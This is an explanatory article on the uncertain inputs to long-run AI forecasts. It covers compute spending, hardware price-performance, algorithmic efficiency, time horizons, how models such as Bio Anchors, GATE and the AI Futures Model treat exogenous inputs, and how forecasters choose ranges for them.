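# Uncertain inputs in long-run AI forecasts: compute spending, hardware progress, scaling laws and the pace of an intelligence explosion

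## The inputs to AI progress and how they combine

Today's commercial AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network, which means running it over large amounts of data and correcting it slightly after each batch. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and since the early 2010s more arithmetic has fairly dependably produced more capable systems. Forecasters looking ten or thirty years ahead therefore tend to start from the supply of computation. They ask how much money developers will spend on computation, how much of it a dollar will buy, and how much capability developers' methods will get out of each operation. Nobody knows these quantities for the 2030s, so forecasters have to estimate each one.

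### The terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on an early forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, estimated that the largest training run in 2023 took around 10^25 FLOP.

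Developers get this arithmetic by buying or renting chips. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. To convert speed into a total number of operations, a forecaster also has to assume how long a chip works before its owner replaces it. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI estimated that a $5,000 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar over its working life. The assumed working life is three years when chip speed grows 30% a year and twelve years when it stops growing, so owners partly make up for slow hardware progress by keeping chips longer.

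One can also start from rental prices, as Denain and Wu (2026) do in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They combine their chosen chip's peak speed (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second), the fraction of that speed achieved in the main phase of training, which they assume is 15 to 35%, and an hourly rental price, which they assume is $1.50 to $3. The extremes of these ranges give about 1.8 × 10^17 to 8.3 × 10^17 operations per dollar, a spread of nearly a factor of five before any projection into the future.

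Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. At a factor of 3, a result that needs 9 units of compute this year needs 3 next year and 1 the year after. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how investment becomes performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance turns an investment *i* into a compute budget, b = f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency turns that budget into performance, p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time.

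Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) had already used the idea to put better chips, more money and better algorithms on a single graph. It measured algorithmic progress narrowly, by how much the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell over time. Using one multiplier for all algorithmic improvements is a simplification, since a new method can help a great deal on one test and hardly at all on another.

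A scaling law connects effective compute to better models. It is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its compute, size or data.

Prediction error means little to most people, and forecasters have lately turned to the time horizon as a measure of what AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and ran AI agents on the same set. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success probability against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon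 of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, possibly faster from 2024 on. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress keeps accelerating. Algorithms are the obvious place for it to begin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, and a better training method can go straight into the next training run. A software intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which the acceleration sustains itself while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Whether that can happen depends on how fast improvements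 get harder to find.

### The accounting identity

The definitions give an identity:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is defined as training spending times operations per dollar times algorithmic efficiency. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest training run of 2023 cost about $61 million and each dollar bought 4 × 10^17 operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If 2023 is the base year, algorithmic efficiency is 1, so effective compute is also 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

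Since the factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too, and the logarithms of those growth factors add. Logarithms are the right scale here because the time it takes to reach any given multiple of today's level is inversely proportional to logarithmic growth. Take the following rates, which are illustrative:

| Input | Growth factor per year | Base-10 logarithm | Share of logarithmic growth |
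|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.0 | 0.477 | 43% |
| Price-performance | 1.4 | 0.146 | 13% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0 | 0.477 | 43% |
| Effective compute | 12.6 | 1.100 | 100% |

The last two inputs are fairly close to published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 1.3x a year for price-performance and about 3x for algorithms.

If developers' spending stays constant from year to year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year. On the logarithmic scale, growth slows by 0.477 out of 1.100, or about 43%, so a hundredfold increase in effective compute takes 3.2 years instead of 1.8. The drop looks larger in ordinary percentages, where growth falls from 1,160% a year to 320%.

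Real data can be broken down in the same way, though less neatly. Epoch AI fitted trends to the training runs of leading models since 2018 and found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips per run 1.69x, and the length of runs 1.53x. These multiply to about 3.6x a year, but training compute measured directly grew 4.2x. The two differ because some models are missing some figures, so the trends are fitted to different sets of models. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about two fifths of the growth, run length for a third, and chip speed for the rest.

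This breakdown differs from the one in the identity, and the terms are not interchangeable. A faster chip may also cost more, so the 1.41 cannot simply be used as the price-performance term. Longer runs are already counted if spending means rent paid per chip-hour, but they are an easily forgotten fourth factor if it means the purchase price of the hardware.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, keeps hardware and software improvements separate because software improvements apply to the entire stock of chips and hardware improvements only to new purchases. A training method three times as efficient, for example, triples the effective compute of every chip that runs it. When the identity is applied to all the chips a company or country has bought over several years, the hardware term therefore lags behind the price-performance of the newest chips.

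The identity also does not capture causal links between its inputs. The example assumed that algorithms would keep improving at 3x a year after spending levelled off. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. In the example, halving the growth of physical compute (spending and price-performance together) without slowing algorithmic progress would reduce logarithmic growth by only 28%. For it to fall by half, algorithmic progress would have to slow as well. The paper's evidence is that log time horizon rises roughly linearly with log training compute within two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This supports the link from training compute to the horizon, but does not test whether algorithmic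 progress would slow if compute growth did.

### From inputs to a date

To estimate a date, a forecaster sets a required level of effective compute, projects each input year by year, multiplies the projections together, and finds the first year in which the product exceeds that level. If a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, growth of 12.6x a year reaches that level in 3.6 years, and growth of 4.2x a year reaches it in 6.4 years.

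Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best-known forecast of this type. Cotra estimated how fast the industry was gaining compute and how much compute artificial general intelligence would require. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls getting a date from these two estimates "a matter of simple division".

Epoch AI's 2023 model replaces the single numbers in the example above with probability distributions. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Each simulation draws a growth rate for spending, a ceiling on the share of world output that can go to one training run, a rate and a limit for algorithmic progress, a few hardware quantities, and a requirement T. It then checks for each year whether algorithmic efficiency times investment times operations per dollar is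 greater than T. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the fraction of simulations that have exceeded T by then. With the default settings, this probability was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

Those settings are now three years old, but the shape of the result is still useful. More than half of the probability falls in the first seven years, while the trends are unconstrained. After that, spending can grow no faster than the world economy, and algorithmic gains approach their limit, so a simulation that has not crossed by then may take decades to do so or never cross.

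T, the compute requirement, cannot be observed in advance, unlike spending and chip prices, which are recorded every year. Epoch AI estimated it by using a scaling law to find how much compute a model would need before a human judge had to read a very long text to tell its output from an expert's. The length came from an internal poll, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second poll estimated how many times slower human judges are than an ideal statistical reasoner, with a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Epoch thought this factor was perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. Davidson, whose framework also compares effective compute with a requirement, calls the requirement for artificial general intelligence "highly uncertain".

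A mistake about the level of a requirement moves the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the true requirement is 100 times higher than assumed, the crossing comes 1.8 years later at growth of 12.6x a year and 3.2 years later at 4.2x. A mistake about a growth rate compounds. This happened to Bio Anchors, if the retrospective is right that its date was about twenty years too late. According to a passage from the retrospective, which a commenter reproduces under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on operations per dollar, and the forecast failed because algorithmic progress ran at 200% a year rather than the 30% they assumed. Over ten years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 14, and 200% growth by 59,000.

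When inputs grow fast, the exact level required matters less, but only while the growth lasts. Two similar requirements would be met a few years apart if growth continued, but may be met a century apart if inputs plateau between them.

Forecasters can count algorithmic progress as either a reduction in the compute required or an increase in the effective compute available, which Davidson treats as equivalent. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* describes the split into compute and compute requirements as the more common of two natural ways to decompose effective compute. Either approach works as long as the forecaster does not count the same improvement on both sides.

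### Three uses of one budget

"Spending" has so far meant the cost of one training run, but the same chips are also used for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models. The AI company Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company's ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models depends on access to that compute (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

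Only a small part of a developer's spending on research and development compute goes to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and a little under $2 billion on inference. These figures are approximate because they draw on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that were never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than large training runs do.

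The split also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after leaning towards research the year before. At Anthropic, serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides spending among those three uses.

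A forecast has to separate the three uses of compute because they enter it in different places. Training compute enters the identity directly. Experiment compute enters indirectly, through the algorithmic progress the experiments make possible. Inference compute limits how much work the finished models can do, including research on the next models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the near future, therefore models the division explicitly. In that scenario, the leading company in 2027 puts 35% of its compute into experiments, 20% into synthetic data and only 5 to 10% into running the AI systems that do the research.

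Projecting training compute therefore takes more than a projection of total spending. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5 as an exception that arrived while data centre construction continued. If a company triples its compute budget in a year and halves the share that goes to its largest training run, spending on that run grows 1.5x, so the growth factor to use in the identity is 1.5 rather than 3.

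## What "exogenous" means and where models draw the line

The worked example above assumed that spending grows 3x a year, and nothing in the arithmetic could change that figure, however capable the resulting AI systems became. Modellers call such an input exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the model. They call a quantity endogenous if the model computes it from other quantities. Every model needs some exogenous inputs, but models of AI's future differ considerably in which quantities they treat this way. The word "exogenous" also causes confusion because people use it for three different properties.

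### Three meanings of one word

In its technical sense, "exogenous" means that the modeller supplies a quantity, as a number or a path over time, rather than having the model compute it. Anyone can check whether a quantity is exogenous by reading the equations.

"Exogenous" can also mean that nothing the model represents affects the quantity in the real world. An input supplied by the forecaster may not meet that condition. For example, a forecaster can enter a schedule of spending on AI chips into a spreadsheet, but companies buy more chips when AI sells well, so actual spending depends on the capabilities the spreadsheet is meant to predict. The schedule therefore contains a guess about that dependence, often unstated. If it extends a past trend, it assumes that capability will keep increasing spending about as strongly as before.

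People who want advice rather than a forecast often use "exogenous" in another sense, to mean that they cannot control the quantity. What counts as exogenous then depends on who is asking. For example, limits on chip exports are exogenous to an AI company but not to the government that sets them.

The amount of heat the Earth can shed, which limits total computation, is exogenous in all three respects. A company's research budget may be exogenous only in the technical one, since the company sets it every year, partly based on its revenue. The reverse occurs in *GATE*, where an imaginary planner chooses how much the whole world invests in AI. That investment is endogenous because the model computes it, but no real person or institution controls it.

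### Uncertainties and levers

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes built the question of control into a framework that they set out in a 2003 book for RAND, an American policy research institute. They wrote for conditions of deep uncertainty, in which the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how likely its possible futures are. Their framework sorts a problem into four parts:

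- exogenous uncertainties (X), the factors outside the decision-maker's control that affect the outcome
- policy levers (L), the actions available to the decision-maker
- relationships (R), the equations or rules that connect the uncertainties and the levers to results
- measures (M), the results that the people involved care about, such as economic output or the number of serious accidents.

An analyst gives each uncertainty a plausible range, draws many combinations from the ranges, and tests a policy against all of them. The analyst then looks for the combinations in which the policy does badly and for sets of actions that would do better there, and tests those actions on a much larger sample, often tens of thousands of futures. By this method's standard, a good policy does acceptably in most of those futures, even if it is not the best in any.

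One proposal for using the method in AI governance treats several of the quantities discussed above as exogenous uncertainties, including large laboratories' spending on compute, the rate at which effective compute improves, the chance that scaling laws hold, and the pace of an intelligence explosion. Its policy levers include monitoring the chip supply chain, licensing laboratories, requiring audits and paying for safety research. Its rule of thumb is that any parameter unaffected by the other parameters can count as an exogenous uncertainty.

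The list breaks this rule. Effective compute is a product that includes spending, so an analyst cannot draw the two growth rates independently. If spending grew 3x and effective compute grew only 2x, chips or algorithms would have to be getting worse. Models in this field are also usually built to compute the pace of an intelligence explosion, not to take it as an input. The levers can affect the uncertainties too, since a licensing scheme that limited training runs would presumably change what laboratories spend. The proposal concedes that the list is abstract and that the right choice depends on the details of the model. That seems correct, because whether an input belongs under X depends on the relationships under R.

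### Three models side by side

Cotra's 2020 forecast took spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency from schedules fixed in advance. Davidson's 2023 framework kept Cotra's idea of a compute requirement, but added feedback from AI's growing abilities to research. The model divides research on chips and algorithms into many tasks, and effective compute determines what share of them AI can do. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the total research input. A growth equation calculates how much this input improves chips and algorithms. Those improvements raise effective compute, which increases the share of tasks AI can do.

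*GATE* borrows several parts from Davidson and places them inside a model of the world economy. The AI Futures Model is narrower and simulates how fast software research speeds up at a single leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released the model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

| Input | Davidson (2023) | *GATE* (2025) | AI Futures Model (2025, revised 2026) |
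|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Supplied growth rates, which step up once AI can do a set share of tasks | Computed: a planner chooses it each year | Supplied, as part of a compute series |
| Hardware price-performance | Computed from hardware research, which AI can partly automate, up to a supplied ceiling | Computed from spending on hardware research, up to a supplied ceiling | Supplied, as part of the compute series |
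| Algorithmic efficiency | Computed from software research, which AI can partly automate, up to a supplied ceiling | Computed from spending on software research, up to a supplied ceiling | Computed from human and AI labour, experiment compute and skill at choosing experiments |
| Human researchers | Supplied growth rates, with a similar step | Not separate: the research input is money | Supplied series |
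| Effective compute needed for full automation | Supplied: median 10^36 FLOP | Supplied: default 10^36.5 FLOP | For coding, inferred from trends and the modellers' estimates |
| World output | Computed | Computed | Not modelled |

Spending in Davidson's model is partly exogenous. The user sets a slower and a faster growth rate, and AI capability determines when the faster one begins, because investors "wake up" once AI can do enough tasks.

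Exogenous inputs strongly affect the results. With Davidson's settings, his model gave a date of about 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How investment responds to returns in GATE

The planner in *GATE* runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each simulated year, it divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. It also divides the available compute between training AI systems and running them. It maximizes the total of present and future consumption, giving less weight to later consumption (by default, 5% less for each year of delay) and to extra consumption when people are already rich.

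Money spent on hardware adds to the stock of compute, but at a price that rises steeply with haste. If Q is the existing stock, H the computing speed per dollar, and n the new compute added in a year as a fraction of Q, the cost is

cost = Q / (χ·a·H) × [(1 + a·n)^χ − 1]

By default, the exponent χ is 4 and the adjustment time a is two years. Adding compute equal to 50% of the existing stock in one year costs 3.75 times what it would without bottlenecks, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. The planner therefore has a reason to spread out its purchases, even when more compute would be very valuable.

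Money spent on research makes chips or algorithms improve faster. For either technology, with efficiency E and a research budget I,

growth rate of E = θ × E^(−φ) × I^λ

The exponent λ describes how much a bigger budget helps, and φ describes how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The paper's estimate of λ is 0.14 for both technologies, so doubling a research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%. At a fixed budget, each doubling of efficiency lowers the later growth rate by about 5% in hardware and 20% in software. The model then multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to a ceiling that is still left, measured on a log scale. Hardware starts at 10^18 operations per year per dollar and has a ceiling of 10^23, so at 10^20.5 it improves half as fast as it would without the ceiling.

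The resulting effective compute determines the share of tasks in the economy that AI can do, which starts at 10%. With the default settings, this share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5. Running a model for longer can make up for some of the training. AI systems work alongside people on the tasks AI can do, which raises output and gives the planner more to divide the following year.

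Returns affect investment through the planner's choice. A program starts with a guess at how to divide output and compute in every year, then adjusts all the years together to raise the total value of consumption. It looks ahead 160 years to report results for 80, so investment in the first year reflects what full automation will be worth decades later. If a user halves the compute needed for full automation, the benefits come sooner and the planner has a reason to invest more right away. In a model that takes the spending path as an input, the same change would leave spending unchanged.

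Many of *GATE*'s inputs are still set outside the model. The user can set the compute for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a range that *GATE* takes from Cotra, and the hardware ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25. The ceiling on software efficiency is even less certain: the paper gives the default as 10,000 times the present level in one place and 100,000 times in another, and allows anything from 50 times to 100 million times. Population grows at 0.25% a year whatever happens to the economy. Productivity outside AI stays constant, so AI cannot speed up science in general. The list of tasks and the order in which AI learns to do them are also fixed, although economic incentives can change the timing.

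Some of these parameters depend on the economy more than they appear to. The hardware ceiling comes from an estimate of the physical limits of today's chip technology, but the calculation also assumes that electricity falls from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour and that a chip lasts ten years. An economy transformed by AI might well change both.

Training data, by contrast, is not in the model at all, which amounts to assuming that a lack of data never slows progress. The paper acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early.

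### What the AI Futures Model takes as given

The AI Futures Model computes software progress from two series that its authors prepared in advance: the leading company's compute and the size of its human research staff. AI first takes over more and more of the coding, so the company can run experiments faster. It also improves at what the authors call "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both abilities further. The model has no separate equation for progress in data, which the authors in effect assume keeps pace with algorithms.

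The model uses what AI systems have done so far to infer how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, whereas *GATE* has a fixed requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP. The December 2025 version did this by extrapolating the time horizon. The August 2026 update added two other methods, one using AI company revenue and the other, which is the preferred method, using estimates of how much AI already speeds up programmers. The time horizon and revenue methods still require a judgment about what level would correspond to full automation of coding. The speed-up method takes the present speed-up and its growth rate as inputs, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI could replace the coding staff.

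AI has no effect on hardware in this model. However capable the simulated systems become, they do not design better chips, build chip factories faster or enlarge the economy that pays for the chips. Two of the model's authors have corrected for this by hand. In December 2025, one put his probability of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%, chiefly because of this omission. In August 2026, another capped the time between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, drawing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Both corrections are reasonable, but neither author derived the size of his correction from an account of how AI would speed up hardware.

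Supplied series also go out of date. In August 2026, the author who introduced the maximum wrote that the series were somewhat rough and had not changed since December 2025, and that he now expected more capital expenditure on AI than he had then. The group's switch from its earlier AI 2027 model to this one gives some indication of how much this could matter. The median date for a superhuman AI programmer became about five years later, and the group attributed roughly one of those years to slower growth in the compute and labour series.

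On the other hand, a supplied series that forecasters treat as uncertain can easily be used to represent a policy choice. The August revision simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, partly so that people can study policies that would leave less compute for AI development. A user can represent such a policy by lowering the compute series. The forecasts are also now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude government intervention, which can be studied separately.

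### When capability pays for compute

It is hard to say whether compute spending is exogenous if better AI brings in more revenue and the company spends that revenue on more compute. The AI Futures Model includes only the first half of this loop. Its revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. But revenue does not feed into the model's compute series, which is set in advance, so a simulated company that earns ten times as much as expected gets no extra chips.

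Spending is therefore exogenous in the technical sense, but it is not independent of capability. The company's managers largely control it, a government could control it through taxes or licences, and an outside forecaster has no control over it.

A small example shows how much the missing link can matter. Suppose a company spends a constant share of each year's revenue on the next year's compute, and revenue grows with the square root of effective compute. A discovery then permanently doubles algorithmic efficiency. If the spending path is supplied as an input, effective compute is twice what it would have been without the discovery, from that year on. If spending depends on revenue, effective compute is 2 times what it would have been in the first year, 2.8 times in the second, 3.4 times in the third, 3.7 times in the fourth, and eventually 4 times. In general, if revenue grows as effective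 compute to the power ε, with ε below 1, the discovery eventually multiplies effective compute by 2^(1/(1−ε)). At ε = 0.9, the multiple is about 11 in the fourth year and eventually about 1,000.

The loop makes no difference at first, so a supplied path is probably good enough for a forecast of a year or two, especially because companies order chips and data centres well ahead. Over ten years, the loop could matter more than anything else in the forecast. But the result also depends heavily on the exponent ε, which nobody knows well, and adding the loop with the wrong value could easily make a forecast worse than leaving it out.

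A model can also count the same effect twice. If spending has grown 3x a year partly because AI revenue was rising, a projection of 3x already includes that much feedback. The revenue loop should add only the effect of capability running ahead of or behind its earlier trend, as in the example, where only the unexpected discovery changes spending. A modeller who keeps spending as a supplied input can at least correlate it with algorithmic progress, so that high spending tends to be drawn together with fast progress.

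Expected revenue is also a link, because investors pay for data centres years before the income arrives, based on what they think AI will earn. The planner in *GATE* is an extreme case of such an investor, since by default it knows exactly how much automation each unit of compute will bring.

### What a model gains and loses

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and thought highly of it. He praised its account of investment in hardware and software, which it treats separately, and its explicit limits on what AI can do and how fast it can advance. He found such limits missing from much of what technology leaders say.

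Endogenous investment is most useful for questions about policy. If a government taxes AI chips, a modeller with a supplied spending path has to guess how far spending will fall. In *GATE*, the tax changes the returns on investment, and the planner recalculates spending. Golub recommended that the paper do more with this by studying how taxes and subsidies would change the simulated paths, because they could have large effects on timelines in a model driven by investment.

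But the model then needs a rule for how investors behave, and the rule can be badly wrong. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. The model's starting values for yearly spending on compute, hardware research and software research total only about $0.3 trillion. Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One reduces the apparent returns to research, because companies capture only part of the benefit, but by itself it barely changed the figure. The other makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. With both switched on, and an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment was still about 15% of world output.

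Potlogea and Ho take this as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that the model may be misspecified and say they cannot identify the main cause of the gap. Misspecification seems the safer explanation, because they call the default prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and that growth depends on the same investment. A supplied series avoids this gap at the start because the modeller begins it at the level of spending that companies report.

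The direction of the error is also unclear. The setting for research benefits can only reduce the planner's investment, but Golub points out that companies competing for a monopoly may invest more than is socially useful, and that they do not bear all the risks they create. He therefore doubts that the world necessarily does too little AI research.

A model that makes an input endogenous still needs outside numbers. To replace one spending path, *GATE* needs a discount rate, an attitude to risk, two parameters for the cost of rapid expansion, and several more for the returns to research. The exponent of 4 in the cost formula is much harder to test than a spending path, which anyone can compare with company accounts. The modellers chose 4 because chip production seemed harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they had used 2.

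Golub's main criticism is that the model also fixes, for the whole simulation, the number that describes how far human and AI work depend on each other. He argues that an AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. He suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would change if this number could vary over time or between parts of the economy. Drawing it from a wide range would not fully meet the objection, because it would still be constant within each run.

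A model's equations can exclude a scenario in advance. In *GATE*, research input is money, which comes from economic output. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year. The model therefore cannot represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes little. The AI Futures Model can represent one because its AI systems do research directly, even though it takes more of its inputs from outside the model than *GATE* does.

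Golub accepts that some of *GATE*'s assumptions are controversial, and he values them as "a starting point to argue about". In its documentation, Epoch AI says that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best plan. It advises users to change the parameters slightly when a result looks strange and check whether the result persists.

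## How ranges are chosen for uncertain inputs

A forecaster who takes an input from outside the model has to give it a value or, more often, a range. Forecasters get these ranges from past trends, physical or economic limits, published estimates, expert opinion and their own judgement. Some write a few contrasting scenarios instead. Most forecasts mix several of these methods, sometimes for a single input.

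### From ranges to probabilities

Monte Carlo sampling is the usual way to turn ranges into a forecast. As in Epoch AI's 2023 model, a program draws a value for each input from a probability distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If 300 of 1,000 runs pass the requirement before 2035, the forecast probability is 30%. With 1,000 runs, the random draws add an error of about 1.5 percentage points. More runs reduce that error but don't correct a badly chosen range.

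An input with a single value adds no uncertainty to the result. Suppose effective compute has to grow a millionfold, physical compute grows 2.8x a year, and algorithms improve by exactly 1.3x a year. Effective compute then reaches the target in 10.7 years in every run. If the program instead draws the algorithmic rate from a range of 1.2x to 3x, the time varies between runs from 6.5 to 11.4 years.

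The forecaster also has to decide how often the program draws a new value for an uncertain input. Suppose compute grows 4.1x a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the program draws one rate for the whole run, a rate one standard deviation too high overstates compute by a factor of about 1.6 after four years. If it draws a new rate every year, high and low years partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 1.3.

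### Fitting a past trend

Extending a past growth rate assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it about as strongly. Statistical software reports how precisely a line fits the chosen data, but the choice of data often matters more.

METR, the research organisation where Kwa and colleagues developed the time horizon, published three doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), depending on which models it included:

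| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years | A five-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13x | 65 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48x | 240 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300x | 1,500 hours |

The leading models at the time could handle tasks of roughly five hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At 40 hours a week, extrapolating from the three windows gives tasks of less than two weeks, six weeks, and almost nine months. Sarma and colleagues estimate that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer trend holds, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent one does.

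The long window contains more models, but using it assumes that a single trend has held since 2019. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies a kink around 2024, when developers began to let models do more computation before answering. The short window is the better guide if that started a lasting change, but if it was a one-time gain, the short window projects a temporary speedup into the future. The data available in January 2026 could not settle this, so a range for the doubling time should probably cover the estimates from all three windows, not just the statistical error around one of them.

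Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to past data and on the years it covers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. A straight line fits the yearly counts from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than an exponential curve does. On the straight line, the yearly count rises by three or four each year and reaches 68 new models in 2030. On the exponential curve, it grows by 18% a year and reaches 162. If the exponential fit stops in 2021, because later records may be incomplete, growth is 25% a year and the 2030 count is 310. If the data start in 2000, the exponential curve fits better than the line.

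### Working from six data points

Some inputs have hardly any historical data to fit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments use. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The forecast projects total training compute and divides it among models of different sizes. One input with little history is the largest training run's share of each year's training compute. At most two developers can train at the largest scale if that share is 50%, and at most twenty can if it is 5%.

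For inputs like this one, Kumar and Manning often had only about six yearly values. The share ranged from 10% in 2024 to 46% in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. They first considered drawing it from a range of 10% to 50%, then lowered the bottom to 5% because low values strongly influence the results.

Forecasters generally have good reason to choose a range wider than the historical one, because new values often fall outside a short record. If seven yearly values are drawn independently from the same distribution, each has a 1/7 chance of being the highest and a 1/7 chance of being the lowest. The chance that the seventh falls outside the range of the first six is 2/7, or 29%. A forecaster who treats the range of six observations as a 90% interval will be overconfident.

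But Kumar and Manning widened the range unevenly. They excluded 2018, when one model used about 78% of the compute, as an outlier. For 2025 to 2028, they replaced a uniform distribution with a log-normal one that favours low values, because they expected more developers to train models at the largest scale. This moved the middle of the distribution from 27.5% to about 16%. That was a reasonable guess in April 2025, but it was a judgement about the future that could not be derived from six data points.

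After 1,000 simulations, their 90% interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 was 103 to 306, with a median of 165. For models above 10^26 FLOP, it was 45 to 148, with a median of 81. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the intervals contained all 24 historical counts. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will hold, but it is weaker than it looks because they had taken the ranges largely from those same years.

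Epoch AI published its forecast five weeks later, using the same database. Its median was about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date was 47, and 80 was at the top of their 90% interval.

### Capping the trend

Exponential growth eventually reaches a limit, so long-range models usually include a ceiling. Using one assumes that the forecaster knows roughly where the limit is and has applied it to the right quantity.

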